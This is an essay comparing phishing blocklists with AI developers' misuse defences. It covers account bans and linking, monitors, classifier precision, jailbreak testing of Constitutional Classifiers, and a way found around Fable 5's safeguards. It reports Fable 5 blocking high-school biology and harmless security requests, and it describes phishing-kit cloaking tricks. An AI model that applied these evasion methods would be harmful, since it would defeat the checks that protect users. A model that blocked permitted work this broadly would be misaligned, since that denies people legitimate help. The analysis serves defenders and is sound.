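The remedy is to make newcomers earn trust. Established members treat every new name badly at first, and newcomers put up with it because they will have a good name afterwards. Somebody who cheats and comes back under a new name is then punished as much as they would be if names were permanent, but every honest newcomer gets the same bad treatment. When an established member cheats a cooperative newcomer, the member gains 2 and the newcomer loses 1, so the pair gains 1 in total, compared with 2 if both had cooperated.

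Friedman and Resnick looked for a less wasteful arrangement than making newcomers accept poor treatment until they earn trust. In theory, members could trust newcomers as long as no established member had misbehaved in the previous round, but this fails once a few people are malicious or someone occasionally makes a mistake. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community with either problem, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than treating newcomers poorly at first.

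Alternatively, the community can charge an entry fee, which lets it trust newcomers immediately but also keeps out honest people for whom membership is worth less than the fee.

Freenom gave away domains ending in .tk and several other country codes until early 2023. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* counted 10,931 .tk domains registered for abuse in 2022, 1,802 in 2023 and 52 in the first ten months of 2024. Over the same period, its count for .shop, where a domain could cost $1, rose from 2,790 to 11,081. Charging for .tk apparently ended most of the abuse there, but attackers could still get cheap domains elsewhere.

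Restrictions on newcomers also have to burden attackers to be effective. Distrusting young domains forces an attacker to wait, but waiting is hardly a burden if the attacker registers a stock of domains in advance, as Oest and colleagues did for their artificial phishing sites.

### Borrowing a good name

An attacker can also use somebody else's reputation instead of building one. The florist's domain is several years old and has honest customers, so a blocklist operator that judged only the domain would let the fake bank page through.

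Respected hosting companies give phishing sites similar protection, which is partly why blocklists miss many of the sites on free website services. The reputation of a server's network address is a weak clue when honest and dishonest customers use the same large provider. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* found that Amazon's networks hosted 96.6 percent of the phishing domains whose server addresses the researchers analysed. No operator could block those networks, because many legitimate websites also run on them.

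### When an attacker uses a domain twice

Past abuse should be the strongest kind of reputation evidence. At least 42 of the 183 phishing sites that avoided prompt blocking in PhishTime shared a domain with another phishing site, so attackers reuse domains.

Oest and colleagues tested how blocklists respond when a domain is reused for phishing. In four of their six rounds, they launched 162 artificial phishing sites that victims would reach through a redirect. After each test ended, they put new phishing pages on the same domains, at different addresses, and reported them the same way. If the blocklist operators treated a domain with a record of phishing as dangerous, they should have blocked most of the new pages from the start.

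Only 4.3 percent of the addresses were. The table shows the share of phishing pages that the desktop lists flagged within seven days.

| How victims reach the page | Safe Browsing, first use | Safe Browsing, second use | SmartScreen, first use | SmartScreen, second use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link-shortening service | 86.1% | 97.2% | 88.0% | 72.7% |
| Redirect from another .com domain | 88.9% | 98.1% | 87.0% | 71.3% |
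| The same, with a block on known crawlers | 84.3% | 95.4% | 86.6% | 67.3% |

Safe Browsing did better and was faster the second time, with median delays of a little over two hours instead of nearly three. Google's system may have treated the domain's past as one clue among several. But part of the gain could have come from timing, because the second test in each round came at least a week after the first, when the failure of September 2019 may have eased.

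SmartScreen did worse on domains where it had already found phishing, so a domain's history can't have had much influence on its verdicts. Mobile Chrome and Safari flagged between 9.3 and 25.9 percent of the pages when the domains were first used and no more than 4.3 percent when they were used a second time.

The old entries were probably still active. In a later check, no list removed an address sooner than 29 days after the researchers reported it. The lists seem to have kept blocking the old pages but not the new ones that opened alongside them, because an entry for one page does not cover the others.

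That caution makes sense for the florist, who may have cleaned up the site since the break-in, but much less for a recently bought domain that has hosted only phishing. An operator that can tell the two apart could block the phishing domain entirely and keep judging the florist's site page by page.

### From one address to a whole campaign

Attackers who replace their domains often keep other things the same, such as a server, a way of naming domains or a security certificate. Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026), in *PhishLumos*, built a system that uses these connections to get from a single address to the rest of the campaign:

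1. The system looks up earlier scans of the address. They may show an error message, or a redirect to an unrelated website, where victims would have found a phishing page.
2. A supervising language model chooses which clue to follow. Other language models then search databases for sites that share the server, the certificate or the domain's history.
3. If several clues point to the same campaign, the system drafts seven to ten search rules that describe it. One rule looked for domains with a suspicious name that sent visitors on to a company's official website, and it turned up 281 more addresses.
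4. The system tries each rule on a small sample and drops the ones that seem too broad.

Signs of cloaking prompt a closer look, but the system needs other evidence before it writes a rule.

The researchers tested PhishLumos on 103 campaigns with 6,020 phishing addresses that analysts at Japan's national computer emergency team had verified. Automated scanners could not get usable phishing content from 77 percent of the addresses. The rules still covered an average of 93.0 percent of each campaign, with a median of 100 percent. Without the step that follows clues to servers, domains and certificates, the average fell to 56.1 percent. Analysing one address took about a minute and cost around 25 cents.

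PhishLumos also found 77,391 addresses that were not in the original data. Of these, 80.5 percent were later flagged by at least one of 90 security scanners. The other 15,000 or so may be phishing sites that every scanner missed, or they may be mistakes. In a test on 1,000 harmless addresses, the false positive rate was 0.1 percent, but those addresses included established companies and popular websites. A small business that shares a server with phishing sites would have been a harder case.

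Chiba and colleagues report that the rules came a median of 192.8 hours, about eight days, before the analysts verified an address. They reconstructed this lead after the fact, since the analysts had verified all the addresses by March 2025 and the language model inside PhishLumos dates from April 2025. The databases it searched may have contained information that nobody had when the campaigns were running. A live test would show how much of the eight-day lead remains.

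### Accounts, stolen keys and resellers

AI developers judge accounts in much the same way as blocklist operators judge domains.

| Phishing | AI service | Difficulty for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| New domain | New account | It has no history, and a banned user can open another |
| Hacked website | Customer's account, used through a stolen key | The history is good but belongs to somebody else |
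| Respected host with many customers | Reseller or platform that passes on many users' requests | Honest and abusive users share one identity |
| Domain owner whose identity the registrar has checked | User in a trusted access programme | The check establishes who the user is, not what they will do |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) documents each of these difficulties. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they show what abusers can do, but not how often they do it.

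In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in regions where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities.

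Other abusers took over accounts with a good record. Software that uses an AI model sends an API key, a secret code the developer uses to identify the customer responsible for the request. Customers sometimes expose their keys by accident, for example in published code. Anthropic lists three benefits for a thief: the key has resale value, somebody else pays for the computing, and the activity appears under the owner's name. One politically motivated hacker used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European parties and media. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

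A developer can compare an account's current traffic with its earlier traffic, which gives it an advantage over somebody judging a hacked website. If a shop's customer service program suddenly starts scanning other companies' networks, the change is a warning that someone may have stolen the shop's key. Cancelling the key stops the thief, but it also interrupts the shop's service until the owner installs a new one.

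Resellers hide many users behind one account. An account that had submitted virus research turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. OpenAI lets legitimate platforms attach an identifier to each end user, but an illicit reseller has a strong incentive to leave it out.

### Linking thousands of accounts

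Large networks of accounts are especially useful for distillation, or training one AI model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when someone does it covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale, and attributes several such campaigns to Chinese AI companies.

It describes Alibaba's as the largest it has measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. In another case, the company Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, no more than an ordinary user might send, so the volume would not look odd to a monitor that judged each account separately.

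Anthropic competes with the companies it names in these attributions, and outsiders can't inspect the traffic behind its claims. But other developers have reported distillation attacks too. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to them since early 2025 and that Google published a tracker of such threats in 2026.

Anthropic's earlier statement, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, describes how resellers spread traffic from large networks of fraudulent accounts over Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms. Closing one account does little to such a network. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them before it acts, so it can ban them together. PhishLumos takes the same approach, but uses servers and certificates where Anthropic uses payment details, connections and patterns of use. In one influence operation,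 investigators connected about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single Claude account because the sites shared their hosting.

Counts of banned accounts are hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Each of the two distillation networks above had several times that many accounts, and a single relay account can serve a dozen people.

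### What a ban costs the abuser

A ban acts as a price, since the abuser has to pay for a new account. The cost per request is the price of an account divided by the number of harmful requests it makes before the ban. Suppose an account costs $20:

- If the developer bans it after 50 harmful requests, each request costs $20 / 50 = $0.40.
- If the developer bans it after five, each request costs $20 / 5 = $4.

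A fraudster who earns $1 from every scam message the model writes makes a profit of 60 cents per request in the first case and loses $3 per request in the second. Banning accounts ten times sooner can therefore end this business even though some requests still get through.

Linking accounts has a similar effect. Suppose a fraudster buys 100 accounts for $2,000 and makes 50 requests with each, one account after another. If the developer recognises the whole set after the tenth account, the fraudster has made 500 requests and loses the 90 unused accounts. Each request has cost $4, even though every account used lasted for all 50 of its requests.

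Someone who needs only one answer is in a different position. If the first request succeeds, the answer costs $20, whether the ban would have come after five requests or fifty. Blocking most attempts raises the price only modestly. Suppose a monitor stops 93 percent of this person's attempts, each independently, and the developer bans every account after five attempts. The chance that all five fail is 0.93⁵, or about 70 percent, so the person needs 3.3 accounts on average and spends about $66. Banning after one attempt would raise this to about $286, which is still very little for someone planning a serious attack, and would also hit many people whom the monitor had flagged by mistake.

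The price of an account deters abusers less if accounts survive for a long time or the abuser is rich. At $20 each, 10,000 accounts would cost $200,000. That is about an eighth of a cent per exchange over 151 million exchanges, before any charges for using the model. Someone who steals a key may pay nothing.

### Trusted access

Raising the price of an account enough to stop a determined attacker would also shut out most honest users. Developers can instead reserve the most dangerous capabilities for users in trusted access programmes. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes sorting answers by subject and releasing the sensitive ones only to users with suitable credentials, such as an affiliation with a recognised institution. It does not settle how developers should verify those credentials.

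Anthropic's experience with biology supports judging the sender. Its classifier is designed to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so it let through most of the requests in two venom and toxin projects that could have led to painkillers or poisons. The company concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such work, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

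Checking credentials would settle the earlier example of the hired tester if the company whose server is being tested confirmed that it hired this person. Such checks work less well when the institution itself is the reason for concern. The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases were real researchers, and the virus research in the grant application was planned for a military institute. Verifying their affiliation would have confirmed who they were but not what the research was for.

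Verified accounts also become more valuable to steal. Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to use an unreleased Claude model, but never succeeded. It also tricked people into completing genuine identity checks for other online services, then took over their verified sessions. Checking users only at registration is therefore not enough.

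### The case against identity checks

Identity checks exclude some honest people. A student, an independent security researcher or a scientist at a little-known institute may have a legitimate reason to ask about a sensitive subject but no credential that the developer recognises. Others have no suitable identity document. The exclusion can reinforce itself, because people without access can't build the record that would earn trust.

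Privacy is the other main objection. A developer that verifies everyone can connect a legal name with questions about illness, debt, sexuality or politics, and a thief or a government might later obtain that record. *What's in a Name?*, a paper on the sociology of anonymity, lists the free flow of communication, protection and experimentation among the reasons for letting people stay anonymous. Its reasons for identifying them include accountability and the need to check eligibility. Friedman and Resnick also thought a general ban on anonymity was undesirable, and pointed out that online support groups for people with AIDS could not function without anonymity.

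Suspicion can drive away even newcomers who would pass a check. Friedman and Resnick describe an online group for parents of premature babies that a hoaxer had deceived for months. The members agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were such parents, and some newcomers found the atmosphere off-putting.

Developers can spare most users this burden by asking for identification only when something looks wrong. Anthropic does this when it detects signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. But developers may also ask people who hide their location for good reasons, such as dissidents, and they have the most to lose by giving their names.

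Friedman and Resnick proposed a compromise called a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An outside organisation checks who a person is and issues them a single pseudonym for each online community, using encryption so that nobody can connect the pseudonym with the person's name. An AI developer could use this to ban someone permanently without learning who they are. Honest newcomers would not have to accept worse treatment at first, because a new name could no longer belong to somebody the developer had already banned. People could still lend or sell their identifiers.

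## False alarms, rare abuse and ambiguous requests

Warnings, blocks and identity checks all depend on flags, and flags are right far more often in some systems than in others. When Google tested its automatic phishing classifier in 2009, about 99 percent of its flags were right. If only one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, an AI monitor with the same error rates would be wrong in more than nine out of ten of its flags.

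### Why Google let some phishing pages through

*Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, 2010) describes the classifier that Google had used since November 2008 to add pages to its blocklist automatically. It scored each page from 0 to 1 based on its address, hosting and content. Pages that scored above 0.5 normally went on the list.

Whittaker and colleagues judged the classifier by its precision, the share of flags that are right, and its recall, the share of phishing pages that it flags. They put precision first, arguing that needless warnings eventually train people to ignore all warnings, so each false alarm also makes the correct entries less useful. A missed page does less lasting damage to the system, because somebody is more likely to report it as it reaches more people.

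An older tool, SpoofGuard, took the opposite approach. When Cranor, Egelman and colleagues tested ten anti-phishing toolbars in *Phinding Phish*, SpoofGuard was very good at identifying fraudulent sites but also flagged a large fraction of the legitimate ones.

Google's test in August 2009 covered about 1.5 million pages, of which 16,967 were phishing. The classifier caught 15,585 of these, missed 1,382 and wrongly flagged 166 harmless pages, or about eight misses for every false alarm. It probably caught a smaller share of phishing pages than the 92 percent these figures imply, because the researchers used Google's own blocklist to decide which pages were phishing, so phishing pages missing from the list counted as harmless.

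The precision was high partly because Google chose which pages to judge. The pages came from user reports and links in spam, and the system excluded any address on a list of 2,778 well-known sites. About 1.1 percent of the remaining pages were phishing, surely a much larger share than on the web as a whole. Even so, Whittaker and colleagues calculated that they needed a false positive rate of 0.1 percent to reach 90 percent precision. They considered an earlier research classifier, with a false positive rate of 3 percent, unusable without human review. It would have raised about three false alarms for every phishing page it caught among the pages Google judged.

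### One harmful exchange in 100,000

An AI developer can't narrow its traffic down in the same way, because a harmful request can come from any user at any time. Precision then depends heavily on the base rate, *b*. If a monitor catches a share *c* of harmful exchanges and has a false positive rate *f*,

precision = *b* × *c* / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

A developer might handle 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. If its monitor catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, it will raise 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 0.9 percent of its flags will be correct. On Google's suspicious pages, about 91 percent of the same monitor's flags would have been correct.

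To reach 90 percent precision with a single check, the developer could afford only about one false flag per 950,000 harmless exchanges. A more practical approach is to send everything the first check flags to a second, more careful one. Suppose the second check keeps 90 percent of the true flags and 1 percent of the false ones:

| | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Harmful exchanges caught |
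|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 95% |
| With a second check that keeps 1% of false flags | 85.5 | 100 | 46% | 85.5% |
| With a second check that keeps 30% of false flags | 85.5 | 3,000 | 2.8% | 85.5% |

If a person needed five minutes to review each flag, the first check alone would create 841 hours of work. Adding the second check would cut this to less than 16 hours, but the system would miss about ten more harmful exchanges.

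The middle row applies only if the two checks make independent mistakes. A developer might have found that the second check wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary harmless traffic, but here it receives only exchanges that the first check flagged, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose. If the same features trigger false flags in both checks, the second might keep 30 percent of the first check's false flags, as in the last row, and precision would drop to 2.8 percent.

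The two checks together miss fewer harmful exchanges when their misses overlap. If the second check would miss 10 of the 100 harmful exchanges, including all five that the first missed, the pair still catches 90. But an attacker has to get past only one check, so each must be hard to evade.

Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what the developer does with a flag. The first check raises about 105 false flags for each true one, so blocking every flagged exchange is worthwhile only if letting a harmful exchange through is at least about 105 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That is easy to believe of help with a biological weapon, but much harder of help with a clumsy scam email. Banning an account harms an honest user more than blocking one answer does, so it should require better evidence.

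### Fewer refusals at a lower cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on this trade-off. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which content to allow or block. A language model wrote harmful and harmless examples for each rule, and software created more by translating and rewording them. The researchers then trained one classifier on requests and another on answers. The answer classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

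A prototype that guarded against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was hard to defeat. In a test with 183 active participants and more than 3,000 estimated hours of effort, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which was too much for a usable product.

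The researchers then added many more rules about harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and switched to a smaller model. With these changes, classifiers for the same weapons refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 percent more computing power. It blocked over 95 percent of a large set of artificial jailbreaks, while the model alone blocked 14 percent. The refusal figure is imprecise because it reflects only 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

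Anthropic also opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025. Four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants received automatic feedback on whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would lack.

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published the next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They found that judging requests and answers separately missed some harmful answers that looked harmless on their own. They replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that judges the answer in the context of the request. This worked better but used 50 percent more compute, so they added a first check that needs little compute.

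In the final design, an activation probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of them to a language model. The system then combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the language model. This flag rate is acceptable because the probe only selects exchanges for closer review, whereas refusing 5.5 percent of all traffic would be intolerable.

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk weakness is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

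| Design | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, small then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

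The clearest gain is that the final design needs little extra computing, roughly 1 percent according to Anthropic. Anthropic also reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the new design's actual improvement was smaller. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design again, it refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, and two of their intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

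The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Testers found one weakness in 198,000 queries, or about 5 per million, compared with 19 per million for the oldest design. Because that rate is based on a single case, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 28 per million. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in 1,736 hours of testing. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row, using substantial effort and automated tools.

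Cunningham and colleagues also offer some evidence on how independent the probe is from a language model. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a language model's than two language models' scores did with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a language model caught more attacks. The precision calculation, however, depends on whether their scores also differ on harmless requests, which this result doesn't show. The probe on its own was also more likely to flag harmless scientific requests.

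When abuse is rare enough, most refusals are wrong even if a system refuses only 0.05 percent of exchanges. At that rate, it would refuse 5,000 out of 10 million exchanges. If 100 of the 10 million were harmful and the system refused all of them, only 2 percent of its refusals would be right.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show whose queries are refused. If toxicologists sent one query in every 2,000, a monitor that refused all of their queries and no others would have a refusal rate of 0.05 percent.

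### Biology and security work blocked in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to block a lot of harmless work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. This margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In an informal test, seconds0 gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, and it blocked 43. It blocked all 15 questions from high-school biology and 11 of the 15 from virology, but none from mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120. The overall block rate of 36 percent reflects the choice of subjects and can't be applied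 to ordinary traffic, but the high-school biology result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Security researchers had similar complaints. The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team, who said the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post.

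Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked this technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic itself said that several less capable models could find the same flaws. The new classifier therefore disrupted honest programmers' work while withholding little from attackers, although it may have made other attacks on the safeguards harder.

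A false alarm on Fable 5 is usually less disruptive than a flat refusal, because the system passes the request to an older model. Anthropic argues that the alternative to broad blocking was to delay the release by weeks or months for users in every field. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related switches to an older model then fell by about 85 percent. Students and patients benefited most, but Anthropic still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

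### Three pairs of identical requests

The August update could help students because their questions are harmless whoever asks them, so a better classifier could stop blocking them by mistake. A professional question about a toxin is harder to classify because somebody developing a drug and somebody making a weapon may use the same words.

Phishing pages seldom raise this difficulty. Whittaker and colleagues define a phishing page as one that claims, without permission, to act for someone else, to trick visitors into doing something they would do only for the real organisation. A reviewer who finds a bank's logo and login form at an unrelated address can usually tell by looking that the page is phishing. Three examples, each with two people who send an AI model the same request, show how much AI misuse differs from phishing.

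A programmer who maintains an open-source payment program and a thief who has copied its code can both ask a model whether the code has a flaw that a thief could exploit. Proof that the programmer maintains the code would distinguish the two requests.

Anthropic partly avoids the question of intent by considering how much an answer adds to what is already available. Its classifiers for Fable 5 are meant to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to allow much of the rest. This rule treats the programmer and the thief the same, so the thief gains little, but the programmer gets no help with the flaws that are hardest to find.

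In the second pair, a pharmacologist and a poisoner both ask how to isolate the part of a snake's venom that makes blood pressure collapse. Anthropic notes that scientists did this to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The developer could use credentials to distinguish the pharmacologist from the poisoner, but not from a colleague in a weapons programme. The two colleagues' purposes may become clear only from what they later do with the substance. In that case, the developer has no record to check when the request arrives.

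Finally, suppose a criminal and a security trainer planning a realistic exercise both ask for working ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The developer doesn't need to know which of them is asking, because Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 block ransomware for everyone, on the grounds that attackers would gain far more from it than defenders.

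Some AI requests are therefore as easy to judge by their content as a phishing page. The hard cases are mostly tasks that both attackers and defenders do, such as breaking into a system, which defenders do to test it. Anthropic separates legitimate cases from harmful ones by asking "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Kramár and colleagues chose cyber misuse for their tests partly because harmful requests closely resemble common defensive ones.

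### Hacked sites and authorised imitations

Phishing has ambiguous cases too, such as the florist's hacked website. The fake page there is clearly phishing, and the only doubt is how much of the site to block.

That decision can still hurt the florist. When Google's list contained several similar addresses, the software sometimes replaced them with one broader entry. It avoided doing this to popular websites, and a person reviewed any popular page before it went on the list. A small shop would have had neither protection. If a phishing kit created enough folders on the florist's site, the software might have blocked all of it.

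Authorised imitations are a better objection. Many companies train their staff by sending them fake phishing emails that link to a copy of a login page. The copy may be identical to a criminal's, and only the company's permission makes it legitimate. Whittaker and colleagues accept this, since their definition of phishing excludes pages that the imitated organisation has approved. PayPal had approved the artificial sites in the PhishTime experiment, so strictly speaking every warning about them was a false positive.

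Whether a page is phishing can therefore depend on permission, just as the legitimacy of a security test does. But authorised copies are presumably rare compared with real phishing pages, so an operator that treats every copy as phishing will seldom be wrong. Legitimate security questions are common, and a developer that treated them all as attacks would mostly block honest people. An operator in doubt can also ask the organisation that the page imitates, because the page names it, whereas a request for exploit code may not name the owner of the target system.

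### What a wrongly blocked person can do

| | Honest website on a blocklist | Honest user of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can notice the mistake | The owner and anyone who gets the warning | Usually only the user, and only if the block is visible |
| What a reviewer can examine | The page | The exchange, and evidence about the user and their work |
| What happens in the meantime | The site loses visitors | An older model may answer instead |
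| What a correction changes | The warning disappears for everyone | A verified user gets fewer blocks; other users get no relief |

Google's reviewers checked the errors that users reported, and one correction was enough to clear a site. They could do this because less than 1 percent of the pages entering the system needed manual review.

An AI user first has to know about the block. Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards against some requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic reversed this after launch, in a statement that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. It promised that users would see every switch to an older model, and that software calling the model directly would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic had hidden these safeguards because users can probe a visible one for weaknesses. A hidden safeguard could be narrower and raise very few false alarms,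 so making safeguards visible may lead to more of them.

A user whose work is ambiguous can apply for verified access. Anthropic runs one programme for life scientists and another for security professionals, which is described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Applicants to the security programme provide details of their identity and security work, and Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. It may reject an applicant because it can't confirm who they are, because of the laws they operate under, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It can also narrow or withdraw access later.

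The hired tester would find this process awkward because approval covers only work on the applicant's own systems. Testing a customer's systems requires a separate application, which only an administrator of an approved organisation can make. Independent researchers can apply as individuals, but only for the lowest of three levels of access, so a freelance tester seems to have no way to get approval for client work.

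## How attackers and defenders adapt to each other

Honest users who are wrongly blocked appeal or apply for verified access, while attackers change their methods, which forces defenders to change theirs. This is an arms race if each side's change alters the other's best move. If a blocklist added entries faster and attackers earned less but kept running their sites the same way, there would be no arms race.

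Blocklists led phishing attackers and defenders to adapt to each other. Without blocklists, an attacker's best strategy is to keep one convincing page online for as long as possible. Once browsers block known addresses, using many addresses for a short time each works better. Listing addresses one at a time then becomes less effective, so defenders do better to look for what the addresses have in common.

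### From blocklists to checks inside the browser

| Defender's change | Attacker's reply |
|---|---|
| Browsers block known addresses | Replace each address soon after using it |
| Crawlers inspect new addresses | Use a kit that hides the page from known crawlers |
| Crawlers imitate victims' browsers and locations | Show the page only after a human action, such as moving the mouse |
| A detector examines the page inside the victim's browser | Use scams without the features that the detector looks for |

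These stages overlap. Internet Explorer 7 had a phishing filter long before researchers built crawlers that imitate victims, and attackers still use all their older ways of evading defenses. Disposable addresses remain common. *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market*, by Interisle, a consulting group that studies cybercrime, counts nearly 85 million new domains under generic endings such as .com in 2025. By mid-May 2026, 8.5 million of them were on blocklists for phishing or other abuse.

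Attackers have recently responded to detectors that look for fake login pages by using device-code phishing. The attacker persuades the victim to enter a code on a company's real login page, which signs in the attacker's device. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that these attacks rose by 1,380 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. That figure comes from the security company Huntress and covers only what it observed. Microsoft described device-code phishing in the first quarter of 2026 as an emerging technique that had not reached the scale of the main trends, so the increase may have started from a small base.

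### The trade in phishing kits

Most attackers don't develop these replies themselves, because they can get them in a kit. Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, examined the code of 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023. They found several kinds of evasion, and many kits used more than one:

- 600 kits (46 percent) turned away visitors from particular network addresses, such as those of search engines and security companies.
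- 439 checked how the visitor's browser described itself.
- 312 looked up the visitor's internet provider and refused some of them. One kit refused any provider with "University" in its name.
- 140 copied the whole phishing site into a folder with a random name and sent visitors there, so that a blocklist entry for one folder would not cover the next.

Another 284 kits, or 22 percent, had no evasion at all, and the evasion methods changed little over the period. Many attackers evidently earn enough from old methods that they have hardly begun to adapt to defenders. But the kits came from a public collection and a security company's feed, so the sample may lack the best-hidden kits.

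Copying is widespread among phishing kits. Their lists of unwanted visitors had about 5.1 million entries, but only about 450,000 different ones, and 126 kits contained an identical set of evasion files. In 276 kits, the main program had exactly the same structure as in at least one other kit. A defender who learns to recognise one of these programs can recognise many sites.

Copied code also gave the researchers a way to reduce the attackers' earnings. Many kits send stolen data to automated accounts on the messaging service Telegram, and the kits' files contain the access codes for these accounts. Ousat and colleagues used the codes to check 292 accounts every three hours for 101 days. The 8,635 messages they received included details of 370 credit cards, which they reported to a major card company. The card issuers cancelled all the cards that were still active.

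Some sellers now rent out a complete service instead of selling files. Axios describes subscriptions that combine kits, servers and AI tools. A central service can update every customer's evasion methods at once, but it gives defenders a single target. One such service, Tycoon2FA, moved to new hosting companies and changed how it registered domains, but Microsoft found that it had recovered only part of its earlier capabilities.

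### What AI-built pages have changed

An attacker can also ask an AI model to build the phishing page. In *PhishGen*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models copy the login pages of Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and Wells Fargo. They ran each copy, as well as 64 real phishing kits that imitated these companies, to test whether it could collect and save a password.

Only 38.7 percent of the AI-built pages that loaded could do this, compared with 57.8 percent of the kits. The most common fault was not saving what the visitor typed. But three of the models beat the kits, with success rates of 71 to 90 percent. GPT 4.1, a commercial model, was among the best, while models without safeguards rarely exceeded 45 percent. People who compared the imitations with the real pages rated their similarity at only 2.02 out of 5 on average.

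*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which an AI system took an average of 29 seconds to build a basic phishing page but succeeded only 31 percent of the time. Phishing kits had already made these pages easy to build, and an attacker still needs a server, a web address and a way to reach victims.

*PhishGen* does not cover hosting or removal, so it can't show how long AI-built sites stay online. Counts of phishing as a whole do not show a clear AI effect:

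- APWG (2026) counted 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, up only slightly from 3.76 million in 2024.
- APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) counted 1,069,681 attacks, 10.1 percent more than in the previous quarter but about 5 percent fewer than a year earlier.
- Interisle reported a 56 percent increase in phishing attacks in its 2026 study of the cybercrime supply chain.

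Such counts depend on who reports phishing and how the researchers group it. The APWG notes that some email systems stop people from forwarding phishing messages to it. *Insights into Blocklist Feeds and Phishing Detection* (Maroofi and Yousefi, 2025) compares two counts of domains that attackers registered, which used similar methods and overlapping sources. Interisle's count rose 35.8 percent from 2024 to 2025, while the NetBeacon Institute's rose 8.1 percent between July 2024 and July 2025. None of these counts separates AI-built sites from the rest.

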